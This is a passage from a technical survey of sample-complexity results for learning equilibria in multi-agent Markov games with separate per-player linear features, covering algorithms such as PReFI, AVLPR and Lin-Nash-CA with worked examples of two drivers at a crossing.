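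The split is more delicate because it requires a fixed value to centre on. A zero-sum game has one, since all its Nash equilibria have the same value V*. OMNI-VI's estimates also satisfy V⁻ ≤ V* ≤ V⁺, so the remainder is small whenever V⁺ and V⁻ are close. But a small change in Q⁺ can make OMNI-VI switch to an action with a much lower Q⁻, which makes V⁻ drop and V⁺ − V⁻ suddenly widen.

Weights assigned to observations before the switch would then rely on variance bounds that no longer hold, the same problem that invalidated the first single-agent proof. Taking minimums with earlier estimates does not obviously help, because OMNI-VI's V⁺ has to bound what player 1 could earn against player 2's current policy, and the earlier estimates were computed for previous policies.

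The method that values each state by solving separate zero-sum games for Q⁺ and Q⁻ looks more promising. Its estimates bound V*, which does not depend on the players' policies. The value of a zero-sum game also never rises when its payoffs fall, so the bounds remain valid after taking minimums and maximums with earlier estimates. The LSVI-UCB++ argument therefore seems to carry over. This would reduce the number of episodes needed to find an approximate Nash equilibrium from d³H⁴/ε² to d²H³/ε² when ε is very small. This argument is only a sketch, and a full proof would also have to check the variances under the policies used for exploration.

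In general-sum games there may be no single value to centre on, as at the crossing, where Ann's average reward depends on which equilibrium the drivers play. A learner's estimates could move from one equilibrium to another as data arrive. The remainder around any fixed value would then stay large, and covering it would still add a large term to the error bound.

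## Giving each player its own features (2023 to 2026)

A tabular game needs one joint feature for every state and combination of actions, so the number of features grows exponentially with the number of players. This is known as the curse of multiagents. With ten players and five actions each, the game needs 5^10, or almost ten million, features per state. In February 2023, Cui and colleagues proposed giving each player i its own known feature map φ_i(s, a_i), which takes only the state and that player's own action. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), independently proposed the same idea that month. In the tabular case, each of the ten players then needs only five features per state.

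Practitioners were already doing something similar with Independent PPO, a deep-learning method in which each agent estimates values from only the state and its own action. Cui and colleagues found the method's good performance surprising because these estimates ignore changes in the other agents' policies.

### The marginal Q function

Each player estimates its marginal Q function. Q_{i,h}^π(s, a_i) is player i's expected reward from step h onwards if it takes action a_i in state s, the others draw their actions from the joint policy π, and everyone follows π afterwards. The function averages over the other players' actions, so it changes when their policies do.

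In the crossing game, Ann's reward for going is 0 if Bob goes and 1 if he waits, and her reward for waiting is 0.25 or 0.75. Her marginal Q function therefore depends on how often Bob goes:

| Bob's probability of going | Ann goes | Ann waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Ann's features can stay the same, (1, 0) for going and (0, 1) for waiting, while the weights change from (0.90, 0.70) to (0.10, 0.30) and her best action switches from going to waiting. If she pooled equal amounts of data from the first and last rows, she would estimate 0.50 for both actions, which is wrong in both cases however much data she has. Transition probabilities can also change. If a collision blocks the road at the next step, the chance that going leads to a blocked road rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

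### Which opponents the assumption covers

The new model assumes that if the other players keep their policies π_{−i} fixed, player i faces approximately a linear MDP in its own features. In the exact case,

E[P_h(· | s, a_i, a_{−i})] = φ_i(s, a_i)·μ_{i,h}(·),  E[r_{i,h}(s, a_i, a_{−i})] = φ_i(s, a_i)·θ_{i,h},

where both expectations are over the others' actions a_{−i}, drawn from π_{−i}. The unknown μ and θ may change with π_{−i}, but the features may not. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) states the assumption in this form. The two original papers differ over which policies π_{−i} it has to cover.

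Wang and colleagues require it for linear argmax policies, in which each player has a weight vector w for each step and takes the action with the largest φ_i(s, a_i)·w. Their condition is a form of completeness. For every function V with values between 0 and H, and whenever the others follow linear argmax policies, there must be a vector θ of length at most H√d such that

E[r_{i,h}(s, a_i, a_{−i}) + V(s′)] = φ_i(s, a_i)·θ for every s and a_i.

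Setting V = 0 shows that the average rewards are linear. Setting V to H on a set of states and 0 elsewhere then shows that the transition probabilities are linear too. With one player, the condition is therefore the same as the linear MDP condition except for the limits on lengths, although Wang and colleagues describe it as strictly weaker.

The condition also holds for opponents who randomise among linear argmax policies, because averaging over the policies averages the vectors θ. Wang and colleagues rely on this because their learning rule adds random noise to w.

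Cui and colleagues allow for errors. Let Q_{i,h}^{π_{−i},V}(s, a_i) be the expected value of r_{i,h} + V_{h+1}(s′) when the others follow π_{−i}. Take any "rollout" policy, and let θ_h be the weights of length at most H√d that best fit this function, by least squares, on the states and actions the rollout policy reaches. Then test the fit along any "target" policy. The features are ν-misspecified if

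|Σ_h E_target[clip(φ_i(s_h, a_{i,h})·θ_h) − Q_{i,h}^{π_{−i},V}(s_h, a_{i,h})]| ≤ ν

for every rollout policy, every target policy, every V in the possible range of values and every π in a set called Π^estimate. Here "clip" limits the prediction at step h to between 0 and H + 1 − h. Π^estimate contains the policies that the learning algorithm has to evaluate.

For example, suppose two states at the last step have the same features but true values of 0.4 and 0.6, and every other fit is exact. If the rollout policy reaches the first state 90% of the time and the second 10%, the fitted value is 0.42. A target policy that always reaches the second state then has an error of 0.18. In the worst case, the rollout policy reaches only the first state and the error is 0.2, so ν = 0.2. But if every policy reached the second state at most 1% of the time and the first state otherwise, ν would be 0.002.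 In the single-agent theory of Jin and colleagues, by contrast, the error ζ must cover the worst state, however rarely it is reached.

(If several weight vectors fit equally well, the definition has to allow the most favourable one. Otherwise even a tabular game would violate it whenever the rollout policy missed a state.)

Cui and colleagues' algorithm, PReFI, finds an (ε + 4ν)-approximate CCE without knowing ν or Π^estimate.

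### Tables, groups of states and congestion

A linear MDP is the special case with one player. Cui and colleagues give three examples with several players:

| Game | Player i has one feature for each | Dimension d_i |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular game with S states | State and own action | S·A_i |
| State abstraction with Z groups | Group of states and own action | Z·A_i |
| Congestion game with F facilities | Facility | F |

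In a tabular game, ν = 0 whatever the other players do.

State abstraction groups similar states and lets the states in each group share features. A group's error is the largest difference between two of its states under the same joint action, either in a player's reward or in the transition probabilities (summing the absolute differences). If these errors add up to at most ν₀ per episode on average under every policy, the game is Hν₀-misspecified. The factor H appears because an error in the transition probabilities can change the predicted value by up to H times the size of that error.

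This result requires every player to act the same way in every state of a group. Suppose the crossing works identically by day and by night, so the two states share features. If Bob always goes by day and waits at night, going is worth 0 to Ann by day and 1 at night, and no function of the shared features can equal both. PReFI meets this requirement automatically, because states with the same features receive the same estimates and the players therefore choose the same policies in them.

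In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of facilities, such as the roads that make up a route. The reward from a road depends on how many players use it, and a player's total reward is the sum over its roads. Player i's feature vector has a 1 for each road on its route and a 0 for every other road, up to a scaling factor that keeps its length at most 1. The weight for a road is the expected reward from it when player i joins the others who use it. With 20 roads there can be up to 2^20 routes, about a million, but player i needs only 20 weights. The weights depend on the others' routes, but the reward is a sum over roads whatever those routes are, so ν = 0 here too.

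### If linearity must hold against every opponent

Wang and colleagues prove in an appendix that requiring linearity against all possible policies of the other players, though simpler, makes a game "essentially tabular".

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob can meet at any of 1,000 crossings, and a collision blocks the road at the next step. Bob's first policy is to wait at every crossing, and his second is to go at crossing 1 and wait at all the others. Let θ and θ′ be the weights that give Ann's probability of a blocked road under the first and second policies.

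Bob's two policies are the same at crossings 2 to 1,000, so Ann's probabilities there are the same under both, and the vector θ′ − θ is perpendicular to all her feature vectors at those crossings. But if she goes at crossing 1, the change in Bob's policy raises the probability of a blocked road from 0 to 1, so θ′ − θ is not perpendicular to her feature vector for going there. That feature vector therefore cannot be a linear combination of her feature vectors at the other crossings. The same argument works for every crossing, so Ann needs at least 1,000 features.

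Wang and colleagues call a state relevant if the players' actions can affect its transitions. They argue that if each of the m players has d features, there are at most d relevant states per player, or dm in total. They conclude that the players can act arbitrarily in all other states, which leaves a game with few states.

The proof doesn't account for rewards, so this conclusion is slightly too strong. Applying the same argument to rewards shows that players can affect each other's rewards in at most dm states. But there may be infinitely many other states in which a player's action affects only that player's immediate reward. Each player can treat those states as a separate linear bandit problem, so only the interaction between players is essentially tabular. Congestion games are consistent with the result because they have just one state.

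Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, nevertheless use the unrestricted assumption that the nominal model is linear in each player's own features under every joint policy. In their games, each player prepares for the worst transitions close to this model. Their guarantees allow infinitely many states, but by the argument above, the nominal model has at most dm relevant states.

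Gai and Shi also describe their assumption as strictly weaker than linearity in joint features, but this is not true in general. Suppose the next state comes from one distribution if Bob goes and from another if he waits. Two joint features describe these transitions for any number of states. With separate features, Ann needs at least one feature per state, because Bob may act differently in each state.

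### What restricting the policies achieves

The proof requires two policies that differ at a single crossing. If Bob's features are the same at all 1,000 crossings, every linear argmax policy makes him act the same way at all of them, so no such pair exists. Two features are then enough for Ann, even with infinitely many crossings.

The restriction doesn't help if Bob's features distinguish the crossings. Suppose he has two features, and let δ be his feature vector for going minus his feature vector for waiting. A linear argmax policy with weight vector w makes Bob go wherever δ·w is positive. If δ points in a different direction at each crossing, at angles between 0 and 180 degrees, then his action changes at one crossing at a time as w rotates. So for every crossing there are two linear argmax policies that differ only there, and Ann again needs 1,000 features, although Bob has two.

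Restricting the policies therefore answers the objection only if opponents have to change their behaviour in many states at once, as they do in state abstraction. This condition can be relaxed somewhat because Cui and colleagues tolerate some error, and a crossing that the players rarely reach adds little to ν.

Cui and colleagues do not fix the set of policies in advance. In their theorem, Π^estimate is the set of policies that PReFI produces during its run. Wang and colleagues work out what these policies look like if each player learns by exponential weights, a standard method that favours actions with high past estimates. The probability of an action is then proportional to

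exp(η Σ_j clip[φ_i(s, a_i)·θ_j + β√(φ_i(s, a_i)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i(s, a_i))]),

where the sum runs over many earlier estimates θ_j and η is a learning rate. At each step, a linear argmax policy depends on a single vector w. This policy depends on many vectors and a matrix, and clipping can make the exponent highly nonlinear in the features.

Whether a game satisfies the assumption therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the game, because changing the learning rule or the bonus changes Π^estimate. The policies also depend on random data, so checking the assumption beforehand means checking every policy the algorithm might produce. Jin and colleagues' weaker alternative to the linear MDP has the same drawback. State abstraction avoids the problem because all of PReFI's policies treat the states in a group alike.

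Cui and colleagues point out that the two papers' guarantees are not directly comparable. One advantage of Wang and colleagues' condition is that you can state it without running an algorithm.

### Linearity against a single expert

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) requires linearity only when the other players follow one particular policy, the expert's. The argument about crossings does not apply here, because it depends on comparing two policies for the same opponent.

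In their setting, the learner must find an approximate Nash equilibrium by observing the actions of experts who play a Nash equilibrium, without seeing any rewards. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to the experts' actions by maximum likelihood. As with other fixed datasets, equilibrium play alone may not show what to do when an opponent deviates.

Viano and colleagues measure this risk with a coefficient C. Let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the experts' play plus a small multiple of the identity, and let φ̄ be a player's average feature vector when it deviates while its opponent follows the expert. C is the largest value of √(φ̄ᵀΛ⁻¹φ̄) over all steps and all deviations that are best responses to policies that cloning might return. If the experts' features are (1, 0) 99% of the time and (0, 1) otherwise, a deviation that always leads to (0, 1) gives C = 10.

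Their first theorem shows that cloning finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium from about H⁵C²dB²/ε² expert trajectories, where B bounds the unknown weights in the model. This bound is 100 times larger for C = 10 than for C = 1. The theorem also assumes that softmax policies, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the features, can approximate the experts' policy. The corresponding coefficient for tabular games is infinite if a deviation reaches a state the experts never visit, but C can stay small if that state's features resemble those of states they do visit.

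If C is large, the learner can instead ask the expert what it would do in any state the learner reaches. To learn player 2's policy, the algorithm lets the expert play as player 2 while player 1 explores. Player 1 then faces a linear MDP and can run LSVI-UCB with zero rewards and a slightly larger bonus. The algorithm records the expert's actions, clones them and repeats the process with the roles reversed.

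This needs about H⁷d⁴B⁴/ε² queries to the expert, regardless of C. With ten features and ten steps, that is about 10¹¹/ε² queries, ignoring the B⁴ factor, constants and logarithms.

The paper tested both methods on a game in which two agents race to a goal on a 3 × 3 grid. Cloning failed with 288 tabular features and with 80 features based on relative positions, but succeeded with 262 features learned by a linear neural network. The interactive method succeeded with both the tabular and the relative features, and learned faster with the smaller set. A deep-learning version of the interactive method won 21% of Connect Four games against an approximate best response, while cloning won none.

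## Algorithms for separate features (2023 to 2026)

LSVI-UCB reuses all its old data, recomputing the regression targets whenever its value estimates change. Reusing old data this way fails with separate features, because each stored reward and next state depended on what the other players did at the time, and their policies have since changed. Recomputing the target updates the value that player i assigns to the recorded next state, but that state still came from the other players' old policies.

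Player i could try to correct for this by weighting each old transition by how much more likely the others' actions have become. Suppose ten players with five actions each start by acting uniformly at random, and the nine others later settle on one action each. On average, only one old transition in 5^9 (about two million) contains the actions they settled on, and it gets a weight of 5^9. This weight grows exponentially with the number of players, so the correction brings back the curse of multiagents.

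Cui and colleagues instead store policies and use them to gather fresh data whenever a player needs an estimate, a method they call policy replay. An old joint policy stays useful after the players change their policies, because following it still leads to the same states. To get data for player i at step h, all players follow a stored policy for h − 1 steps. At step h, player i keeps following it while the others switch to their current policies, so the reward and next state reflect how the others play now.

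Zanette and Wainwright had already used this technique in 2022 to stabilise Q-learning for a single agent, and *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* had used it for tabular games.

### PReFI, step by step

In each epoch, PReFI, the algorithm of Cui and colleagues, computes a new joint policy and adds it to a list of stored policies called the policy cover (unrelated to covering numbers). At each step h, from H back to 1, the players go through J inner rounds. In each round they do the following.

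1. For each player i in turn, gather a fresh dataset by policy replay, drawing a stored policy at random for each episode.
2. Fit two regressions on φ_i, with targets r + V⁺_{h+1}(s′) and r + V⁻_{h+1}(s′), over weight vectors of length at most H√d_max. Add the bonus β√(φ_iᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i) to the first fit to get Q⁺, and subtract it from the second to get Q⁻.
3. Let each player update its policy at step h with a no-regret rule, using Q⁺ as the payoff of each action.

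After J rounds, the new policy at step h is an even mixture of the joint policies from those rounds. V⁺ and V⁻ are the averages of Q⁺ and Q⁻ over the rounds, and the algorithm raises V⁺ slightly to allow for the learners' regret.

A no-regret rule guarantees that the learner does almost as well as the best fixed action in hindsight, whatever payoffs it faces. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the exponential weights method has total regret of at most √(J log(A)/2) over J rounds with A actions. With five actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 90, or 0.009 per round.

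If every player's average regret is small, no player could have gained much by playing one fixed action in every round. The average of the players' joint strategies over the rounds is therefore an approximate CCE of the one-step game. OMNI-VI computes its CCE from a table of payoffs for all joint actions. No-regret learning doesn't build this table, because each player needs only its own Q⁺.

The players play the mixture by using a shared random seed to pick one of the J rounds. The seed coordinates them as the traffic light does at the crossing. Each player then draws its own action from its policy in that round.

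Earlier algorithms for tabular games used no-regret bandit rules, which use only the payoff of the action taken. An equivalent rule for separate features would have to handle linear payoffs that change arbitrarily, with a different set of feature vectors in each state. Cui and colleagues say that whether such a rule exists is largely an open problem. PReFI avoids needing one because the other players run the same algorithm and can keep their policies fixed while player i collects a batch of data. The regression then estimates the payoffs of all actions at once.

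### Optimism and the growth of the cover

The proof of optimism resembles the one for OMNI-VI, with the regret guarantee in place of the definition of a CCE. If Q⁺_j is the estimate in round j, then

V⁺_h(s) ≥ max_a (1/J) Σ_j Q⁺_j(s, a) ≥ max_a (1/J) Σ_j E[r + V⁺_{h+1}(s′)].

The regret allowance gives the first inequality and the bonuses give the second. By backward induction, V⁺ is at least what player i could earn with its best response. V⁻ is at most what player i actually earns, so V⁺ − V⁻ is an upper bound on its gain from deviating. If the features are only approximately right, both bounds hold up to the error ν. At the end, PReFI finds the largest V⁺ − V⁻ among the players in each epoch and returns the policy from the epoch where this value was smallest.

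The players run a new policy repeatedly to decide how much weight to give it in the cover. After each episode, they add the squared width φ_iᵀΛ⁻¹φ_i to a counter for each player and step. When any counter reaches a threshold, they store the policy with the number of episodes they played and start a new epoch.

Suppose there is one player, one step and one feature that always equals 1, with λ = 1 and a threshold of 3. The first policy runs for 3 episodes. The second has a squared width of 1/4 and runs for 12, and the third runs for 48. After ten epochs, the total exceeds a million episodes. Because the epoch lengths grow geometrically, the number of epochs grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

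### Fresh data remove the cover over value functions

The players compute V⁺_{h+1} and fix the others' policies for round j before they gather that round's dataset at step h. Given the history up to that point, the new episodes are independent draws from a single distribution, and the function in the regression targets is fixed. This avoids the dependence that forced Jin and colleagues to cover all possible value functions.

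Cui and colleagues can therefore use a lemma about ordinary regression. Suppose there are n independent pairs of features and targets, where the features have length at most 1 and the targets have size at most H. Let θ̂ be the best fit to the data among weights of length at most W, and θ* the best fit to the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, their distance, measured with the expected Gram matrix, is at most

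8(W + H)√(d log(32Wn(W + H)) + log(1/δ) + λ).

PReFI applies the lemma to every regression it runs, with a union bound over players, epochs, steps and inner rounds. With ten players, 1,000 epochs, ten steps and 10,000 rounds, there are a billion combinations, and the logarithm of that number is about 21. By comparison, covering the bonus matrix alone contributed about 2,450 in the single-agent example with ten features.

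A direct cover would also have been far larger here, because V⁺ averages over J rounds and the policy in each round depends on the estimates from all earlier rounds. The cover would need on the order of Jd² parameters, or a million for 10,000 rounds and ten features.

The union bound replaces the cover over value functions, but the term d log(32Wn(W + H)) remains. This term is about as large as the log covering number for linear weights, and it comes from fitting d unknown numbers.

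β is still of order d_max·H, as in LSVI-UCB, because the lemma's bound is proportional to W, which is H√d_max. The bound depends on W because the features may be misspecified, and the best linear fit to a nonlinear function can be wrong by as much as W at some states. If the features are exact, the errors lie between −H and H, and the older inequality for a fixed function would give a β of order H√d_max. Fresh data would then remove the factor of √d that the cover adds for a single agent.

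### Where m⁴H¹⁰d_max⁴ comes from

PReFI finds an (ε + 4ν)-approximate CCE in about m⁴H¹⁰d_max⁴ log(A_max)/ε⁴ episodes, where A_max is the largest number of actions any player has. From here on, d and A stand for d_max and A_max. The cost is a product of five numbers:

| Factor | Size, up to logarithms | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Players | m | Each player needs its own dataset |
| Steps | H | Each step needs its own datasets |
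| Inner rounds J | H⁴ log(A)/ε² | Regret adds H²√(log(A)/J) to the gap |
| Epochs | mHd | Each epoch enlarges one of mH determinants |
| Episodes per dataset | m²H⁴d³/ε² | Bonuses add mHβ√d, divided by the root of this number |

The regret term contains H² because payoffs range up to H and the error adds up over H steps. Each epoch but the last multiplies at least one of the mH determinants by a fixed factor, and no determinant can grow that way more than about d times, up to a logarithm. In the last row, β is of order dH, so the bonuses fall below ε once the dataset contains m²H²·β²·d/ε² episodes, which is m²H⁴d³/ε². (The paper's list of parameters has d² here, but its proof uses d³, and only d³ gives the stated total.)

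With ten players, ten features, ten steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the maximum reward), the product is 10^18 episodes before constants and logarithms. Each of the 10,000 inner rounds uses a billion fresh episodes for each player, and the players repeat these rounds at every step in every epoch.

Two of these factors look too large. With exact features, the smaller β would reduce d⁴ to d³. The proof also introduces a factor of m by replacing the largest gap among the players with the sum of all m gaps before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz first and then summing the squared widths over players leaves √m, so each dataset would need only one factor of m.

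For a single agent, PReFI needs no inner rounds and uses about H⁶d⁴/ε² episodes. LSVI-UCB needs d³H⁴/ε², so redrawing the data at each step and epoch increases the number of episodes by a factor of dH². Redrawing is necessary in a game, where the data can't be reused.

### Variants of PReFI

To find a correlated equilibrium instead of a CCE, the players use a rule with small swap regret. Swap regret compares a player's payoff with what it could have earned by consistently replacing each action with a fixed alternative. This takes about A times as many inner rounds and multiplies the total number of samples by A.

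PReFI needs little coordination. Each player sees only the state and its own features, actions and rewards. Besides the shared seeds, the players exchange a constant number of bits per epoch to announce that a counter has reached its threshold and to track the best policy. Another version needs no messages because it stores each new policy immediately, without running it to update any counters. Its sample complexity is higher, at m⁵H¹³d⁶/ε⁶.

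In tabular games, Cui and colleagues do much better with a separate algorithm, PReBO. A table has no features linking states, so each player can explore its own actions with an ordinary bandit rule while the policy cover handles exploration of the states. This removes the inner loop and gives a sample complexity of H⁶S²A/ε². The previous best for policies that depend only on the state and step was H¹¹S³A/ε³. An older method, V-learning, needs only H⁵SA/ε² samples, but its policies depend on the history of play.

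### AVLPR uses one episode where PReFI uses a batch

Wang and colleagues also replay old policies, but their algorithm reaches a rate of 1/ε². They call the basic version V-learning with policy replay (VLPR) and the accelerated version AVLPR. In each iteration, the players explore with an even mixture of all earlier policies. The algorithm works backwards from step H. At each step, one subroutine uses no-regret learning to find an approximate CCE, and another estimates each player's value.

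PReFI's sample complexity contains a factor of 1/ε⁴ because it runs on the order of 1/ε² inner rounds and uses a batch of order 1/ε² samples in each. AVLPR instead uses a single-sample estimate in each round. Each estimate is very noisy, but regret depends on sums over many rounds, in which much of the noise cancels. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to a regret bound that depends on the squares of the estimates, combined with concentration inequalities that use variances.

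The acceleration is also essential, because recomputing the policy at every iteration would again take on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. The algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations, and recomputing at iteration t takes about t inner rounds, so n iterations would take 1 + 2 + … + n rounds. AVLPR recomputes the policy only when a measure of the new information has grown enough. For 1,000 iterations, recomputing every time takes about 500,000 rounds, while recomputing only when t doubles takes about 1,000.

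The sample complexity is m²H⁶d⁴A⁵/ε², according to *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* by Dai, Cui and Du. The factor A⁵ comes from exploration at step h, where a player chooses its action uniformly at random. This factor is 100,000 with ten actions, and it makes the bound useless for large action sets, even those with few features, such as the million routes through a network of 20 roads.

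Wang and colleagues used uniform exploration because AVLPR requires an advance bound on how far the policy might be from equilibrium in each state. Getting this bound when exploring with learned policies would require a high-probability regret bound for linear bandits with changing states and payoffs, which was an open problem.

Other subroutines that satisfy the same conditions can replace these two, so the framework isn't restricted to linear features. Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm, DOPMD, for more general function classes. It finds a weaker kind of CCE, in which players consider deviating only to policies from a given class.

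### Removing the dependence on the number of actions

Dai, Cui and Du kept AVLPR's 1/ε² dependence but let players explore with their old policies instead of uniformly. But estimates from single episodes can then be very large. If Σ is the average of φφᵀ under the exploration policy, an episode with features φ and outcome y gives the weight estimate Σ⁻¹φy, which is correct on average.

Suppose Bob goes with probability 0.1, so that going is worth 0.90 to Ann and waiting is worth 0.70. Suppose also that each outcome equals its average. If Ann explores evenly, her estimated weights are (1.8, 0) after she goes and (0, 1.4) after she waits. If her old policies wait only 1% of the time, a single episode in which she waits gives an estimate of 70. The estimates for waiting still average 0.70, but no useful bound holds for a single estimate.

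Dai and colleagues handle this with two new techniques. The first lets the bound on each state's gap be random, as long as it is valid with high probability and small on average. The players repeat the subroutine several times and, in each state, keep the run with the smallest sum of the players' bounds. By Markov's inequality, each run has at least a 50% chance that its sum is at most twice the expected value. With ten runs, the chance that all of them exceed that limit is less than 0.1%. The players must all use the same run in a given state, because each player's gap depends on what the others did in that run.

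Dai and colleagues' second technique gives each action a bonus based on its own largest possible error, divided by the number of rounds J. A standard concentration inequality would instead add the largest possible error of any single estimate to the bound. That error can be of order J after J rounds, while the regret has to be of order √J. Rarely explored actions can have large bonuses, but the player seldom takes them, so the average bonus under its policy stays small.

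They also borrow a correction from earlier work on single agents. Their algorithm minimises losses using exponential weights, which fails if an estimated loss is a large negative number. With a learning rate of 1/√J and J = 10,000, a loss of −10,000 would multiply an action's weight by e^100. The correction removes the large negative part of each estimate and adds back its average, estimated from separate data, so the mean stays the same.

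The resulting sample complexity is m⁴H⁶d⁵/ε², with only logarithmic dependence on A. The full bound also includes a factor of log S, so it doesn't cover infinitely many states. For Go's 3^361 possible positions, log S is only about 400.

Dai and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Fan and colleagues (2024), which achieves m²H⁶d²/ε² with a simulator that can return to any state the players have already visited. The simulator lets each player build a small set of representative state-action pairs and learn from them.

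### Nash equilibria when players improve in turn

Wang and colleagues note that finding a Nash equilibrium in general games can take a number of samples exponential in m. Cui and colleagues show that separate features make this feasible in potential games. In a potential game, when one player alone changes its policy, a single function Φ of the joint policy changes by exactly as much as that player's expected reward. Congestion games are potential games, and so are games in which all players share the same reward.

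The crossing is also a potential game. Its potential is 0.25 when exactly one driver goes and 0 otherwise. If both drivers go, each would gain 0.25 by waiting. If only Ann switches, they reach a Nash equilibrium. If both switch at once, both wait. Each would then gain 0.25 by going, so they could alternate forever.

The algorithm, Lin-Nash-CA, therefore lets only one player switch at a time. In each round, every player in turn looks for a best response while the others keep their policies fixed. If the largest estimated gain exceeds ε/2, the player with that gain adopts its new policy. Otherwise the algorithm stops, and no player can gain much by deviating.

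Each switch raises Φ by a fixed fraction of ε. Since Φ can rise by at most mH in total, there are on the order of mH/ε rounds, each with m searches for a best response. Each search uses the one-player version of PReFI and takes H⁶d⁴/ε², so the total is m²H⁷d⁴/ε³.

While the other players keep their policies fixed, player i faces a single-agent problem, so it can safely reuse its data during the search. Cui and colleagues allow any suitable single-agent method. With exact features, LSVI-UCB's sample complexity of d³H⁴/ε² would give a total of about m²H⁵d³/ε³.

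In a congestion game with m players and F facilities, each search is a linear bandit problem, and the searches take m²F²/ε³ plays in total. With ten drivers, 20 roads and ε = 0.1, that is about 40 million plays. The previous decentralised bound, m¹²F⁶/ε⁶, gives more than 10^25 plays. A centralised method needs only m²F/ε², or 200,000.

### Preparing for changed transitions

A policy learned in one environment may do badly if the transitions later differ slightly. Gai and Shi study games in which each player i tries to do well under the worst transitions within total variation distance σ_i of a nominal model. The distance applies to player i's transition probabilities averaged over the other players' actions. If each joint action had its own set of possible transitions, the number of sets would grow exponentially with m.

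The worst-case value of an action is not linear in its features, even when the nominal transitions are. Suppose one distribution always leads to a state worth 1, another always leads to a state worth 0, and σ_i = 0.1. The worst case moves a probability of 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, so the two distributions are worth 0.9 and 0. An even mixture of them is worth 0.4, not the average of 0.45. A regression that assumes linear worst-case values would therefore be wrong. In the online setting, Gai and Shi first use ridge regression to learn about the nominal transitions, which are linear.

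With a simulator, their algorithm finds an approximate CCE using H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples. The state space may be infinite, so the algorithm samples only a carefully chosen finite set of state-action pairs and generalises from them.

Without a simulator, the players learn from episodes whose transitions may come from anywhere in the uncertainty set. The worst transitions depend on the unknown value function, so the algorithm approximates them using pessimistic value estimates. Its regret over K episodes is of order dAH²√K, so reaching an average gap of ε takes about d²A²H⁴/ε² episodes. An earlier result by Zheng and Lin (2025) used joint features, so in a tabular game its bound grows exponentially with the number of players. It also needed an extra assumption about the lowest possible value.

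### The rates side by side

The table omits constants and logarithms. The last column uses m = d = H = 10, A = 5 and ε = 1, which means two states for the tabular algorithm.

| Algorithm | Finds | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReFI | CCE | m⁴H¹⁰d⁴/ε⁴ | 10^18 |
| PReFI without messages | CCE | m⁵H¹³d⁶/ε⁶ | 10^24 |
| AVLPR | CCE | m²H⁶d⁴A⁵/ε² | 3 × 10^15 |
| Dai, Cui and Du | CCE | m⁴H⁶d⁵/ε² | 10^15 |
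| Fan and colleagues, local simulator | CCE | m²H⁶d²/ε² | 10^10 |
| Lin-Nash-CA, potential games | Nash | m²H⁷d⁴/ε³ | 10^13 |
| PReBO, tabular games | CCE | H⁶S²A/ε² | 2 × 10^7 |
| Robust games, simulator | Robust CCE | H⁹d³/ε⁴ | 10^12 |
| Robust games, online | Robust CCE | d²A²H⁴/ε² | 2.5 × 10^7 |

The rows rest on different assumptions. Gai and Shi's online rate for robust games looks far better than the rates for ordinary games, but it requires the nominal model to be linear against every joint policy, which severely limits how the players can interact.

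Avoiding exponential growth in the number of players gives a smaller sample bound only when there are many players. In 2021, Liu, Yu, Bai and Jin gave a tabular algorithm that learns the joint game with a bound of H⁴S²/ε² times the number of joint actions. With two states, ten steps, five actions per player and ε = 1, this bound is smaller than PReFI's for up to 21 players and smaller than Dai and colleagues' for up to 16. PReBO's bound becomes smaller than the tabular one at four players. Algorithms for separate features have the clearest advantage over tabular methods when there are too many states to list.

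The single-agent lower bound also applies to these games, because the other players' actions may have no effect. In the hardest cases, finding an approximate CCE therefore takes at least on the order of d²H³/ε² episodes. The rate of Dai and colleagues has the same dependence on ε but is larger by a factor of m⁴d³H³. Because the lower bound comes from games in which only one player's actions matter, it does not establish how much of the m⁴ factor is necessary.
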